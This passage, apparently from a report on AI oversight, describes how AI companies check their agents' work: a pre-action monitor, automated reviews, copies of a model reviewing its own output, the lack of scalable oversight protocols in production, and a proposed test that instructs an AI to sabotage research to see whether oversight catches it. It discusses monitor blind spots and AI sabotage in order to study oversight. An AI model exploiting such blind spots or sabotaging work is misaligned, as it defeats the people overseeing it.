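Anthropic's monitor, which screens agents' actions before they happen, is one example of automated checking in everyday use. Bodkin and colleagues also cite a post by Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, about the steps companies go through as they adopt AI. He places Anthropic on step 3, "pushing toward 4". They describe the safeguards at step 3 as automatic reviews and controls on what goes into the agents, with people involved only in exceptional cases. At step 4, hundreds or thousands of agents run at once, and Claude starts most of them.

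An OpenAI researcher who posts as roon wrote that staff have "really no choice" but to have another copy of Astra read or use Astra's output. Two copies of one model are especially likely to share blind spots, although a fresh copy can still catch careless mistakes. Both accounts are informal remarks by employees, so they don't show how either company checks its most important work.

Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a frontier AI company using a scalable oversight protocol, such as debate, in production. Companies may be using some without saying so. An AI reviewer that comments on a pull request also resembles the single critique that gave most of the benefit in Elasky and colleagues' experiment. But that experiment was informative because it had a known right answer for each case and measured whether the critic was better than the judge, and pull request reviews lack both.

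Bodkin and colleagues discuss a proposal that would supply some of this evidence. A company would instruct an AI to sabotage the company's research, for example by spoiling an experiment, and record whether its everyday oversight catches the attempt. This would test the whole oversight system, including any blind spots its models share, but only against the kinds of sabotage the company thought to try.
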